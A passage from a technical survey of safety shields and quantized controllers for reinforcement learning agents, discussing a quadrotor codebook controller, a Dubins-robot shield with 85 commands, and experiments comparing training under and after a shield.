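Yuceel and colleagues could design their signals. Picasso (2008), in *Stabilization of quantized linear systems*, studies devices that come with a fixed list of inputs, such as a stepper motor that can only stand still, step forward or step back. He credits Delchamps with the basic result that a fixed finite list of inputs cannot bring an unstable system to rest at its equilibrium, or even keep it arbitrarily close. Near the equilibrium, every non-zero input overshoots, and a zero input lets the state drift away.

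*Control Synthesis for Practical Stabilization of Quantized Linear Systems* (Picasso and Bicchi, 2005) makes this precise for unstable linear plants with one input and evenly spaced input values. In suitable coordinates, the inputs can keep the state in a bounded set around the origin only if that set is at least as wide as the input spacing in every direction. *Hypercubes are minimal controlled invariants for discrete-time linear systems* (Bicchi, 2008) finds a smallest controlled invariant set within the family of cubes introduced in that earlier work.

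Their formulas also give the number of steps that extra inputs save. For x' = 1.5x + u with inputs spaced 0.2 apart, the interval [−1, 1] is controlled invariant if the inputs run from −0.6 to 0.6, which is seven values. These seven can also bring any state in it into [−0.1, 0.1], the narrowest interval possible, in up to five steps. Nine values, up to ±0.8, take at most three steps, and eleven, up to ±1, take at most two. Doing it in one step would require inputs up to ±1.4, which the actuator cannot produce.

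### Learning a partition and a codebook

The quadrotor's state has twelve coordinates, three each for position, velocity, angles and rotation rates. The controller sets the thrust and three torques. Yuceel and colleagues choose Q as the set where V(x) = xᵀPx is at most 5, an ellipsoid around the hover state. The matrix P comes from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard feedback design for linear models. Each signal lasts one period of 0.02 seconds and consists of two constant inputs, each held for 0.01 seconds.

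Finding the best regions directly is hard, so they are learned by training a vector-quantized autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to one entry, or code, from a finite list called the codebook. Its encoder maps the state to a point and picks the nearest of up to 8,192 codes. All states with the same code form a region. The decoder turns the code into a control signal.

The training loss penalizes simulated trajectories that leave Q, large inputs, and encoder outputs that lie far from their codes. Another term pushes the network to use fewer codes, with weights that protect codes whose regions still have many violations. Training oversamples states near the boundary of Q, where violations are most likely. After training, Yuceel and colleagues delete rarely used codes and reassign their states to the nearest remaining code.

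### The certificate

The encoder is an invertible affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) because an arbitrary neural network would produce regions too irregular to verify. The affine map makes every region a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces. Each region is verified as follows.

1. Take the part of the region inside Q and simulate its centroid for 0.01 seconds under the input.
2. Compute a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how fast two trajectories can move apart, and enlarge the region by the factor e^(0.01·L) around the simulated path. Enclose the result in a polytope. Since L must hold wherever the trajectories go, recompute it on the larger polytope until it stops rising.
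3. Prove that V does not increase anywhere in the part of this polytope inside Q.
4. Repeat with the second input, starting from that part of the polytope.

If V never increases, it stays at or below 5 on any trajectory that starts with V at or below 5. The proof in step 3 uses sum-of-squares programming. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative, and a solver can search for such sums efficiently. Here the solver searches for one that implies the rate of change of V is at most zero wherever the polytope's inequalities hold.

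This requires polynomial dynamics, but the quadrotor's equations contain sines and cosines. Yuceel and colleagues replace these with third-order Taylor approximations, and their theorem covers only the resulting surrogate model. Over ten million trajectories of 0.02 seconds, the value of V differed between the two models by at most 0.007, or 0.14 per cent of the limit. That difference is small, but it could be larger on trajectories that were not sampled, and the proof includes no margin for it. Training and the closed-loop simulations also use the surrogate, so the success rates below apply to that model. The model includes no disturbance.

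The condition on V is stricter than safety requires, since V could rise briefly deep inside Q without danger. It also seems impossible to meet around the hover state. To stop V from rising in every direction there, a constant input would have to balance the quadrotor exactly, with thrust equal to weight. With that input, a quadrotor slightly too high and slowly climbing would keep climbing, and V would rise. A region with the hover state in its interior should therefore fail the condition, and the published algorithm makes no exception for it. Either several regions meet exactly at hover, or the solver accepted such a region because of its numerical tolerance.

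### What the simulations found

Yuceel and colleagues started 100,000 simulations at random states in Q and ran each for ten seconds.

| Controller | Regions | Runs that never left Q |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, after pruning | 26 | 99.979% |
| Learned, before pruning | 171 | 99.989% |
| Learned regions with LQR signals | 171 | 0% |
| Uniform grid with a neural network | 4,096 | 99.975% |
| Uniform grid with LQR feedback | 2.2 million | 76.870% |

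The 4,096-cell grid divides each of the twelve coordinates into two intervals, and a separately trained network gives each cell its own control signal. The larger grid divides each coordinate into five, which gives 244 million cells, 2.2 million of which touch Q. On this grid, the controller applies LQR feedback based on the current cell every 0.01 seconds. Even with the finer division, the states within one cell differ too much to share a single LQR input.

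The 157-fold reduction is 4,096 divided by 26. The paper's conclusion pairs that figure with a codebook of 14, for which the ratio would be about 293. The two controllers are practically equal in safety, with 21 and 25 failures in 100,000 runs. The 157-fold ratio somewhat overstates the learned codebook's advantage, because only the learned controller was pruned. Before pruning, the reduction was 24-fold. Cells of the uniform grid could also share signals, and Tomar and colleagues merged cells in this way.

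Increasing the pressure on codebook size reduced the number of signals from 36 to 14, with nearly all runs still safe. Below 14, fewer than a tenth of the runs stayed in Q. Fourteen is the smallest number with which this architecture kept nearly all runs safe, but a different architecture might need fewer. The entropy bound gives little help in finding the minimum because the quadrotor's linearized model at hover has no unstable eigenvalues, so the formula for linear systems gives an entropy of zero and a bound of one signal.

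Certification succeeded mostly for the larger codebooks. It failed for some of intermediate size and for all that had collapsed. Even certified controllers left Q in up to 0.01 per cent of simulated runs, which Yuceel and colleagues attribute to accumulated integration error.

### Reading the region from a camera

A controller with 26 signals only needs to identify which of 26 regions contains the state. Yuceel and colleagues tested how coarse a camera could be by training an image network to estimate the state from recent greyscale pictures of a printed marker. They retrained it at each resolution and ran 1,000 ten-second simulations. About 99 per cent stayed in Q at resolutions down to roughly 65 by 65 pixels. About 58 per cent did at 40 pixels, and almost every run left Q below 30. Many of the departures were brief. At resolutions down to about 30 pixels, more than 99 per cent of trajectories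 were inside Q at the end of each control signal.

The network still estimated all twelve coordinates because training it only to identify the region proved fragile. The test also used a single codebook, so it gives a workable resolution for this controller but no evidence that a smaller codebook tolerates a worse camera.

### Enough for safety, too few for a learner

A shield's table should list many safe inputs per cell so that a learning agent can choose among them, whereas a minimal controller has one signal per region. In the scalar plant, all four input grids below keep all ten cells winning, but they differ greatly in how much choice they leave the agent.

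| Input grid | Number of inputs | Safe inputs per cell, from centre to edge |
|---|---|---|
| {−0.8, 0.8} | 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| {−0.6, 0.6} | 2 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| {−1, 0, 1} | 3 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Spacing 0.2 | 11 | 8, 7, 6, 4, 3 |

With ±0.8, an agent that may pick only from the table has no decisions left, because the table is already a complete controller. The same is true of the quadrotor's codebook. When Yuceel and colleagues kept the 171 regions but replaced each signal with the one LQR would produce from the region's centroid, no run stayed in Q. Even this sensible substitute failed because the regions fit their own signals.

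Gentle control also requires more than the minimum number of groups of cells. In a two-dimensional linear example, Tomar and colleagues reduced the same grid-based table to one input per cell in two ways. Choosing the inputs that the table permitted most often gave 10 groups of cells, while choosing the smallest safe input in each cell gave 135.

A short list of signals can still support a permissive shield if the shield uses the successor check. In the scalar plant, the winning region under ±0.8 is all of [−1, 1], so the check accepts the same continuous inputs as it would with eleven samples, and the two values serve only as the fallback. The quadrotor's codebook could also serve as a fallback. The shield would allow any input that keeps the state inside Q for the next 0.02 seconds, and otherwise apply the codebook signal for the current region. Yuceel and colleagues did not try this. Such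 a shield would confine the agent to Q, which they chose close to hover so that the linear design and the polynomial surrogate would stay accurate. An agent that had to fly outside Q would need a larger set, and how many signals that set would require is unknown.

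## A mobile robot shielded with 85 speed and steering commands

The quadrotor's codebook had only one signal per region, so a learning agent had no choice of action. Corsi and colleagues designed their robot shield to work alongside a learned controller with its own objective, so the safe-action table has to offer several commands in each cell. Each command pairs a speed with a turning rate, and the input grid holds 85 commands.

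### The robot and its grids

The model is a Dubins vehicle, a simple description of a car-like robot that travels in the direction it faces. The state consists of a position (x, y) and a heading θ. One time step lasts τ = 0.1 seconds and changes the state as follows:

x' = x + v·cos θ·τ + w₁

y' = y + v·sin θ·τ + w₂

θ' = θ + a·τ + w₃

The speed v has five values from −0.4 to 0.4, spaced 0.2 apart, and negative speeds mean reversing. The turning rate a has 17 values from −4 to 4 radians per second, spaced 0.5 apart. The disturbances w₁ and w₂ can shift each position coordinate by up to 0.01 per step, and w₃ can shift the heading by up to 0.02 radians. At full speed the robot moves 0.04 length units in a step. A turn affects the robot's path only from the next step on, because the position equations use the heading at the start of the step.

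Corsi and colleagues computed shields on three state grids. Cells on the coarsest grid are 0.10 wide in each position coordinate and 0.30 radians wide in heading. These widths are 0.08 and 0.25 on the middle grid, and 0.06 and 0.20 on the finest. The robot sees a square of side 2 around itself. Within that square, the coarsest grid has 8,400 cells and 714,000 cell-command pairs, and the finest has about 35,000 cells and three million pairs.

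### Obstacles that come into view

The robot moves through unknown terrain, so the set of safe states changes whenever an obstacle appears. Preparing a shield for every arrangement of obstacles is infeasible, because even the coarsest grid has 400 position cells and therefore 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements. Corsi and colleagues instead compute one table per position cell in advance, as if that cell were the only obstacle. At run time, the shield keeps a command only if the table of every cell that contains an obstacle allows it.

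Some cells may end up with an empty list, because each obstacle alone leaves some commands safe but no command is safe for all the obstacles. So the fixed-point computation runs once more, on the few transitions that remain, and removes these cells and any whose safety depended on them. Corsi and colleagues prove that this gives the same shield as a full computation for all the obstacles together.

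The input grid can also leave a cell with no allowed commands when safe ones exist. If one obstacle rules out every turning rate below 1.1 and another rules out every rate above 1.4, the rates in between are safe, but the nearest samples are 1.0 and 1.5, so the cell's list is empty. A shield computed all at once would also lose the cell.

Corsi and colleagues treat everything outside the visible square as an obstacle and model it as a fence 0.3 thick. The robot can move at most 0.05 in any direction per step, so it cannot cross the fence in a single step. Each shield thus keeps the robot inside the square that was visible when the shield took effect. After the robot moves, a shield for the new square replaces the old one if the robot's state lies in the new winning region. Otherwise the old shield stays in use, which is safe because the obstacles do not move.

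The grid moves with the robot, so a wall rarely runs exactly along a grid line and can appear almost one cell thicker than it is.

### Minimal intervention in theory and in the table

A minimally intervening shield overrides a proposed input only when some disturbance could otherwise push the system out of the region where the shield works. (Corsi and colleagues originally required this of every input and not just the proposed one, so a shield could have intervened only where no safe input existed. They corrected the condition in a later version.)

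Let C*(x) contain every input that keeps the system safe from the state x, whatever the disturbances do, and that leaves a safe input available at every later step. The theorem states that every minimally intervening shield S* has this form:

S*(x, u) = u, if u is in C*(x)

S*(x, u) = some u' in C*(x), otherwise

An input outside C*(x) might lead to a violation, because C*(x) is the largest set of safe inputs. The shield must therefore output a member of C*(x). If the proposed input is already a member, replacing it would be an unnecessary intervention.

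C*(x) is defined for the real system, and the implementation uses the safe-action table instead. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the shield less permissive, but they do not discuss off-grid actions, which are never in the table. Even in open space, the shield would change a proposed speed of 0.31 and turning rate of 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.

That override violates the paper's own definition, because no disturbance could have carried the robot out of the winning region. The successor check would allow the proposal, and it takes little computation for this robot. The possible next states form a box 0.02 wide in each position coordinate and 0.04 radians wide in heading. This box is narrower than a cell in every direction on all three grids, so it overlaps at most eight cells.

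### Did the agent choose from the 85 commands?

Whether any of this affected the experiments depends on which inputs the learned controller could propose. Corsi and colleagues define the controller as a function that maps the history of states to an input in U, and they list the 85 sampled pairs as the control inputs for the experiment. The plainest reading is that U is this finite list. In that case, the controller can propose only inputs that are in the table, and the cells are the only difference between the shield and the setting of the theorem.

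The evidence is not conclusive, because the paper elsewhere describes 0.2 and 0.5 as the grid sizes that discretize the input space, which suggests that the underlying range is continuous. The paper also doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm or specify whether its outputs were discrete. The experiments therefore give no evidence about how the shield handles off-grid actions.

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026), a later paper on a similar problem, concerns a vehicle that moves across a grid towards a wall, with limits on its speed, acceleration and further rates of change. For every safe history, the shield stores the commands that are safe against all disturbances, and the paper makes clear that the agent's policy picks only from these commands.

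### The nearest allowed command

The theorem doesn't specify which command in C*(x) the shield should substitute. Corsi and colleagues choose the one with the smallest Euclidean distance to the proposed command. Each command combines a speed and a turning rate, so the distance depends on the units of both. Stopping a robot that proposed full speed is a change of 0.4, while moving the turning rate by one sample is a change of 0.5, so the shield stops the robot when the table allows both. Even switching from full speed forward to full reverse, a change of 0.8, is a smaller change than moving the turning rate by two samples. If speed were measured in a unit ten times smaller, the speed values would be ten times larger and the shield would tend to steer instead.

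Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, also propose the nearest safe action for continuous inputs, though only in one sentence. Their shield, which is for systems with unknown dynamics, uses recorded transitions to estimate a lower bound on the probability that the system stays inside a given set for a certain number of steps. It lists the actions for which this bound is high enough, and if the agent proposes any other action, it substitutes a listed one. With discrete actions, Hashimoto and colleagues suggest the listed action that the agent rates highest.

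The theory assumes a finite set of actions, and the experiment does not test continuous ones. It uses a modified version of MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The car has three actions: thrust left, no thrust and thrust right. The statistical model gives each action its own block of coefficients, so it has no estimate for a thrust between two of them, and a continuous version would need a different model.

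With a deep Q-network as the learning agent, the shield kept all 30 training runs in the safe set, compared with 9 of 30 without it, and the number of runs that reached the goal at least once rose from 23 to 28. With SARSA, an older learning algorithm, safety improved by the same amount, but the number that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20. Hashimoto and colleagues say this happened because the shield is conservative: the car needs momentum, and the shield restricts it near the edge of the safe region.

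### How far rounding moves the robot

If a continuous agent controlled the robot, with speeds between −0.4 and 0.4 and turning rates between −4 and 4, its proposed command would differ from the nearest sample by at most 0.1 in speed and 0.25 in turning rate. Over a step of 0.1 seconds, these differences would change the robot's position by at most 0.01 and its heading by at most 0.025 radians.

| | Position | Heading (radians) |
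|---|---|---|
| Largest rounding error per step | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| Disturbance bound per step | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Cell width, coarsest grid | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Cell width, middle grid | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Cell width, finest grid | 0.06 | 0.20 |

In a single step, rounding can therefore move the robot as much as the worst disturbance can, and turn it slightly more. The errors are small, at 8 to 17 per cent of a cell width. These figures hold only where the table allows the nearest sample. Close to an obstacle, the nearest allowed command may be much further from the original one.

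The rounding error makes the agent less accurate but does not endanger the robot. Input boxes, as in the one-dimensional plant, would avoid the rounding. The method of Reissig and colleagues allows for bounded disturbances, so the simplest way to build the boxes is to add the rounding error to the disturbance bounds. This raises the bounds from 0.01 to 0.02 in position and from 0.02 to 0.045 in heading.

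With the larger heading bound of 0.045, every command leads to the same heading cells as before, except perhaps at the seam where −π meets π. In one step, the sampled turning rates rotate the robot by multiples of 0.05 radians, and the heading cells on all three grids are also multiples of 0.05 wide. Before the disturbance is added, the range of next headings therefore either lines up with the cells or ends at least 0.05 short of the next cell boundary. In the first case, the smaller bound already made the range spill into both neighbours, and in the second, a disturbance of at most 0.045 cannot reach the boundary.

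If we ignore the small effect of the uncertain heading, the position bound widens the range of next positions in each coordinate from 0.12 to 0.14 on the coarsest grid and from 0.08 to 0.10 on the finest. The relative increase is larger on the finest grid, 25 per cent against 17 per cent, because the cells shrink while the input spacing stays the same.

The effect is easiest to see next to a long straight wall that runs along a grid line. The cells that border the wall include states that touch it, so a safe command must move the robot away from the wall by at least the disturbance bound. At full speed, forwards or backwards, the robot moves 0.04. If its heading makes an angle φ with the wall, it can move 0.04·sin φ away from the wall.

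- With the original bound of 0.01, φ must be at least 14.5 degrees. Headings closer to parallel fail in the first round of the fixed-point computation, and they make up 16 per cent of all headings.
- With a bound of 0.02, φ must be at least 30 degrees, and a third of all headings fail.
- A more careful calculation uses the fact that only proposals between 0.3 and 0.4 round to the sample 0.4, so the robot moves at least 0.03. The limit is then 19.5 degrees, and 22 per cent of headings fail.

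These percentages assume an exact heading. A command must work for every heading in the cell, so the actual losses are somewhat larger in all three cases. The successor check avoids the extra loss because it leaves the table unchanged.

The successor check also allows some safe commands that the cell's table excludes. Suppose the robot faces the wall squarely from a distance of 0.05 and proposes to move forward at a speed of 0.3. It would end up between 0.01 and 0.03 from the wall and could still reverse from there. On the coarsest grid, however, the commands listed for this cell must also be safe for a robot that is already touching the wall. A disturbance could push that robot into the wall if it stood still, so the only speeds listed are −0.2 and −0.4. The nearest-command rule therefore makes the robot reverse, while the successor check allows the proposed command. A finer input grid would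 not help, since every forward speed is unsafe for some state in the cell.

### What the experiments measured

The learned controller was trained to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. It had access to the whole map, while the shield had access only to its own square. For each of the three grids, Corsi and colleagues ran the controller with the shield on 70 randomly generated navigation problems, and the robot stayed safe in all of them. They call this unsurprising, since the shields are correct by construction, and the simulated robot followed the model that the proof assumes.

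The offline times on a personal computer were as follows:

| Cell widths (position, heading) | Building the abstraction | Computing the single-obstacle tables |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.30 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08, 0.25 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06, 0.20 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

The finest grid has about 4.2 times as many cells as the coarsest, and building its abstraction took 4.4 times as long. Computing the tables took more than nine times as long, partly because each additional position cell needs its own table.

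At run time, combining the tables took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. Recomputing the shield from scratch took up to five times as long on the finest grid. Both are slow for a robot with a control period of 0.1 seconds, since a real robot cannot pause for the computation as a simulation can. The handover rule may offer a workaround. The old shield remains valid while the obstacles stand still, so the robot could follow it until the new one is ready, provided it stays inside the older square. Corsi and colleagues did not test this.

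All three settings used the same input grid, with spacings of 0.2 and 0.5, so the experiments do not show what is lost by discretizing the inputs. Corsi and colleagues also left out the size of the winning region, arguing that the construction already guarantees permissiveness, and did not report how often the shield intervened. That guarantee holds only relative to the abstraction, and the omitted numbers would show how much permissiveness is lost.

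Measuring the effect would require shields with the same cells and different input grids. Halving both spacings gives 9 speeds and 33 turning rates, or 297 commands, about 3.5 times the present 85. If the offline times grow in proportion, each of the two stages on the finest grid would take a little over half an hour. The extra commands would probably add few safe cells near a straight wall, because the robot's escape depends on its highest speed, which the present grid already includes. They would halve the rounding error in open space, and they could add safe cells in narrow passages where the safe turning rates fall between two samples.

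### Runs that got stuck

In some simulations the robot got stuck. Corsi and colleagues describe this as a known problem with shielding and leave it to future work, without saying how many runs it affected or why. The wall example suggests one possible cause. A robot one cell further back may drive forwards, but as soon as it enters the cell next to the wall, the table forces it to reverse. If its goal lies within that last cell, the robot will keep moving safely back and forth forever.

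Safety alone does not forbid this, because a robot can avoid every collision without ever reaching its goal. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Follow the STARs* that requiring progress is harder than requiring safety, because there is no largest table and no finite stretch of behaviour proves that a robot will never arrive. Their shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero, as an ordinary masking shield does, and also marks groups of actions that lead towards the goal. Each time the agent passes up such an action, a counter rises and the shield makes that action more likely, until the agent takes it and the counter resets. An adjustable parameter sets how quickly the probability increases.

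Anand and colleagues prove that this works if the system is a known finite model. They also tested it on a simulated lunar lander with continuous dynamics, using a crude two-dimensional grid that assumes each engine command moves the craft by exactly one cell. No proof covers that case, but with a well-chosen parameter the craft landed safely on its pad in 87 per cent of 200 simulations, although it was originally trained only to land safely anywhere. The method reweights the probabilities of a finite list of actions, so it would suit a robot whose agent chooses among 85 commands. An agent with continuous actions would first have to switch to such a list.

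## Agents that learn with the shield's own few actions

An agent that chooses from the shield's own list of inputs never proposes an off-grid action, so the shield can look up each choice in its table without first rounding a value such as a speed of 0.31. The agents in Brorholt and colleagues' 2023 experiments work this way, picking one of two or three actions at regular intervals. Between choices the system moves continuously, sometimes with random jumps such as a bounce.

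### Switches and samples

A short list costs nothing if the machine has no other settings. That is true of some of their five systems but not all.

| System | Actions | Does anything lie between them? |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | move fast, move slowly | Not in the model |
| Bouncing ball | hit, do nothing | Not in the model, though a real player could vary the force |
| Power converter | store energy, release it | No, it is a switch |
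| Oil pump | on, off | No, it is a switch |
| Cruise control | accelerate, hold speed, decelerate | Yes, every milder acceleration |

In the bouncing-ball game, the player chooses every 0.1 seconds whether to hit the ball. A hit has an effect only if the ball is at least 4 metres high. It sends a rising ball back down and speeds up a slowly falling one to 4 metres per second. The ball loses 3 to 15 per cent of its speed each time it bounces on the ground, so without hits it comes to rest. The player has to keep it bouncing with as few hits as possible.

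The converter raises a 10-volt input to 15 volts by storing energy in a coil and then releasing it. The output must stay within half a volt of 15, and the agent should switch as rarely as possible. The oil pump fills a vessel that must not run low or overflow, while machines draw oil in a roughly known pattern that repeats every 20 seconds. Once off, the pump has to stay off for two seconds. The shield therefore prevents the agent from switching it off when the vessel might run low in that time, and forces it off only at the last moment before an overflow. In both systems the agent controls a continuous quantity, voltage or volume, through the timing of its switches, so a longer list of actions would be meaningless.

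In cruise control, the car has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it, and the car in front may accelerate or brake at any time. Here, by contrast, the three actions are samples of a continuous range, because a real car can also brake at half strength. Leaving out the actions in between is therefore a loss caused by discretization.

The first cruise-control grid, with about 190,000 cells, was so coarse that the computation classified even the starting state as unsafe. Halving the cell width in each of the three dimensions produced 1.5 million cells and a shield that kept every test run safe. Brorholt and colleagues used the same three accelerations throughout, so it is unknown whether a few milder ones would have made the coarse grid work.

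### Shielding during or after training

For each system, Brorholt and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. The first had no shield, only a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each safety violation during training. The second learned in the same way, but a shield corrected its actions after training (post-shielding). The third learned under the shield and could choose only safe actions from the start (pre-shielding). The researchers repeated each training run ten times and evaluated every resulting agent on 1,000 runs.

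Unshielded agents with low penalties had the lowest costs but violated safety. Higher penalties made violations rarer but did not eliminate them. Shielded agents performed better when they had trained under the shield.

Brorholt and colleagues examined cruise control more closely because a post-shield often has a choice of replacement actions. For example, when the agent chooses to accelerate, the table may list both holding and braking. Their baseline picks a replacement at random. They also tried picking the one that leads to the fewest interventions, the one that leads to the lowest cost, and the one the agent rates highest. The agent had trained for 12,000 episodes with a penalty of 10.

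| Agent | Cost | Change | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-shielded, random replacement | 11,371 | baseline | 13.50 |
| Post-shielded, fewest interventions | 11,791 | +3.7% | 11.43 |
| Post-shielded, lowest cost | 10,768 | −5.3% | 17.43 |
| Post-shielded, agent's preference | 11,493 | +1.1% | 14.55 |
| Pre-shielded | 6,912 | −39.2% | not applicable |

The paper gives −1.1 per cent for the agent's preference, but 11,493 is 1.1 per cent above 11,371. The minus sign is evidently a misprint, and following the agent's preference was slightly worse than choosing at random. The table gives no measure of spread, so a difference this small may be noise.

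The best replacement rule closed less than a seventh of the gap to the pre-shielded agent. With only three actions, there are few possible replacements. If the car is too close to hold its speed safely, accelerating is also unsafe, so braking is the only action left. Rules can differ only when the agent picks an unsafe acceleration and both holding speed and braking are safe.

Fewer interventions also went with higher cost. The rule that minimized interventions had the highest cost, while the post-shielded agent with the lowest cost needed 29 per cent more interventions than the baseline. The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how much a shield reduces performance.

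### Why training under the shield wins

Suppose a car can follow at three distances, near, middle and far, with penalties of 1, 4 and 9 per step. An agent trained without a shield learns to drive up close and stay there, for a penalty of 1 per step. If a shield is then added that allows only braking at the near distance, and braking drops the car back to far, the agent repeatedly accelerates to middle and then to near, where the shield makes it brake. Its average penalty is (1 + 9 + 4)/3, or about 4.7 per step. An agent trained under the shield would learn to stay at middle, for a penalty of 4 per step, because near leads to far.

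Each correction in this example is sensible, but the agent's plan relies on a move that the shield forbids, so better replacements cannot fix it. Brorholt and colleagues explain their results the same way, saying that the pre-shielded agent learns a nearly optimal strategy given the shield, whereas the post-shielded agent may have learned an unsafe strategy that conflicts with it. This also explains why choosing replacements by the agent's own preference did not help, since the agent rates actions as if no shield will interfere later.

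An agent trained under a shield also has less to learn. In the bouncing-ball game, the pre-shielded agent never explored the unsafe part of the state space. It learned faster than the post-shielded agent, and its strategy was much simpler.

A shield does not always speed up learning. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) tested a shield that keeps the probability of an accident below a chosen limit. They trained agents on small finite problems with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm, with and without the shield. The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout, but on most problems they learned slightly more slowly than the unshielded ones. They were much slower on a bridge-crossing problem, because the unshielded agent walked straight through lava while the shielded one had to find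 the way across the bridge. Learning speed alone is not a fair comparison, because an unshielded agent can ignore the safety limit and so solves an easier problem. Two other methods, which learn to respect a safety constraint without a shield, earned less reward than the shielded agents on every problem.

### Lists that change from cell to cell

A neural network has a fixed number of outputs, but the number of safe actions can vary from cell to cell. The usual solution is to give every action in the full list its own output and mask those that the safe-action table forbids in the current cell. Numbering the safe actions afresh in each cell would not work well, because the second output might mean "hold" in one cell and "brake" in the next. Masking preserves the learned ratio between the probabilities of the remaining actions. For example, if the network gives accelerating a probability of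 0.5, holding 0.3 and braking 0.2, and the table forbids accelerating, the masked probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. A post-shield with random replacement would split the 0.5 evenly between holding and braking, giving them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45.

Some algorithms learn a value Q(s, a) for each action a in state s, an estimate of the total future reward, instead of a probability. They need the mask in two places. The agent must pick the best action among the safe ones, and the learning rule must do the same when it looks ahead. After a step from s to s' with reward r, the algorithm corrects Q(s, a) by a fraction of

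r + γ · max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and the maximum covers only the actions a' that are safe in s'. If the maximum covered all actions, the near distance in the car example would keep its high value, since the algorithm would assume that the car could stay there.

With a mask, the system always carries out the action the agent chooses, so the record of the agent's experience needs no correction. But Krasowski and colleagues warn that if the shield can verify only one or a few actions, a masked agent cannot learn properly, because it cannot try alternatives and compare them.

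A simple mask is not enough for the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. It allows a small risk, so the agent may also mix two actions at random, for example a safe one most of the time and a riskier one occasionally. The number of mixtures that exactly use up the permitted risk varies from state to state, so they give the network one output for every ordered pair of actions, or 16 for four actions. A pair stands for its first action if that action is safe enough. If only the second is safe enough, the pair stands for the mixture with as much of the first action as the risk limit permits. If neither is, it stands for a weighted average of the options that remain. Several outputs may stand for the same option, but every option is covered, and the meaning of each output changes only gradually as the state changes. If the limit is zero, as in a grid-based shield, and the table lists at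 least one of the two actions, a pair stands for its first action if the table lists it and otherwise for its second.

### New grids, old lists

Later work built on the 2023 experiments improved the grid but kept the same action lists. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) changes the coordinates so that the cells fit the system's motion. For the bouncing ball, the grid uses mechanical energy instead of height, because energy stays constant while the ball is in the air. This cut the number of cells from 520,000 to 650 and the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds.

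In the other two systems, the available actions are samples from a continuous range. A satellite orbits a centre among obstacles and in each step can keep its radius or change it by 1 per cent in either direction. A cart balances a pole, and the controller pushes it left or right with a fixed force of 10 newtons. The agents for all three systems learned without a shield, with a shield computed on the original grid, or with one computed on the transformed grid.

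| Shield | Satellite (higher is better) | Bouncing ball (lower is better) | Cart and pole (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.123 | 39.9 | 0.007 |
| Original grid | 0.786 | 37.6 | 0.019 |
| Transformed grid | 1.499 | 36.6 | 0.001 |

These agents learned in the original coordinates. The satellite's return nearly doubled when the shield used a different grid with the same three actions. The original grid wrongly marked a large area around the central obstacle as unsafe, and targets that appeared there were probably out of reach. A poor grid can thus make a shielded agent worse than an unshielded one, even if the action list is adequate.

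The cart has two opposite inputs and no zero input, like the grid {−1, 1} that left the scalar plant x' = 1.5x + u + w with an empty winning region. Two inputs are enough for the cart because each has a small effect. If the pole is upright and at rest, a push of 10 newtons tilts it by about 0.003 radians in one control period of 0.02 seconds, and the pole may lean up to 0.2095 radians either way. In the scalar plant, each input shifted the state by half the width of the safe set. A controller that acts often can imitate a gentle push by alternating between two strong ones, but it has to switch constantly.

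Cell size still matters for the cart. In the original coordinates, a 20 by 20 grid left no safe cells, but a 30 by 30 grid left some. To find better coordinates, the 2024 paper ran the fixed-point computation on the coarse grid for only three rounds, fitted a curve through the middle of the remaining region, and measured the pole's rotation speed relative to that curve. A 20 by 20 grid was then enough.

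*Uppaal Coshy*, the 2025 tool, automates the process for models with finite action lists. Brorholt and colleagues first trained a bouncing-ball agent only to minimize cost. It learned never to hit the ball, which stopped bouncing in all 10,000 test runs. An agent trained under the shield averaged 34.6 hits per two-minute run, and the ball kept bouncing in all 10,000 runs. Letting the time between choices vary randomly from 0.05 to 0.1 seconds changed the shield slightly.

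The experiments in the three papers vary the cell size, the number of simulated points, the penalties, the coordinates and the decision times, but none varies the action list for a given system. This is natural for a pump, but for cruise control, the satellite and the cart, it leaves open how much a longer list would improve performance.

### How many values a learner needs

Experiments without shields give some idea of the answer. The usual policy for continuous actions is Gaussian, meaning that the network outputs the centre of a bell curve and the agent draws its action from that curve. In *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization*, Tang and Agrawal (2019) replaced this policy with a choice among K evenly spaced values in each action dimension.

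A Gaussian policy has one peak, which is a disadvantage when two different actions are good and those between them are bad, as when a robot can pass a pillar on either side. In a one-step problem whose reward has several peaks, four of five Gaussian agents settled on a worse solution, while all the agents that chose among 11 discrete values found the best one.

On simulated walking robots the results were mixed. The scores below are for agents trained with PPO.

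| Task | Gaussian | Discrete | Discrete with ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3,905 | 5,119 | 6,018 |
| Two-legged walker | 3,500 | 3,390 | 4,249 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 4,445 | 3,256 | 3,690 |

The last column addresses a weakness of plain lists, which is that the network does not know that 0.4 lies between 0.2 and 0.6. In the ordered version, the network computes for each value j a number s_j between 0 and 1, which can be read as its confidence that the action should be at least that large. The score of value i is

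sum of log s_j for j ≤ i, plus sum of log(1 − s_j) for j > i

Evidence for one value therefore also raises the scores of its neighbours. Both discrete columns show the best result from three list lengths (7, 11 and 15), which favours them slightly. The Gaussian policy's poor results may also be partly due to details of its design. On another version of the humanoid, a Gaussian policy whose centre could not leave the permitted range scored 5,863, compared with 4,084 for the plain list and 4,884 for the ordered one.

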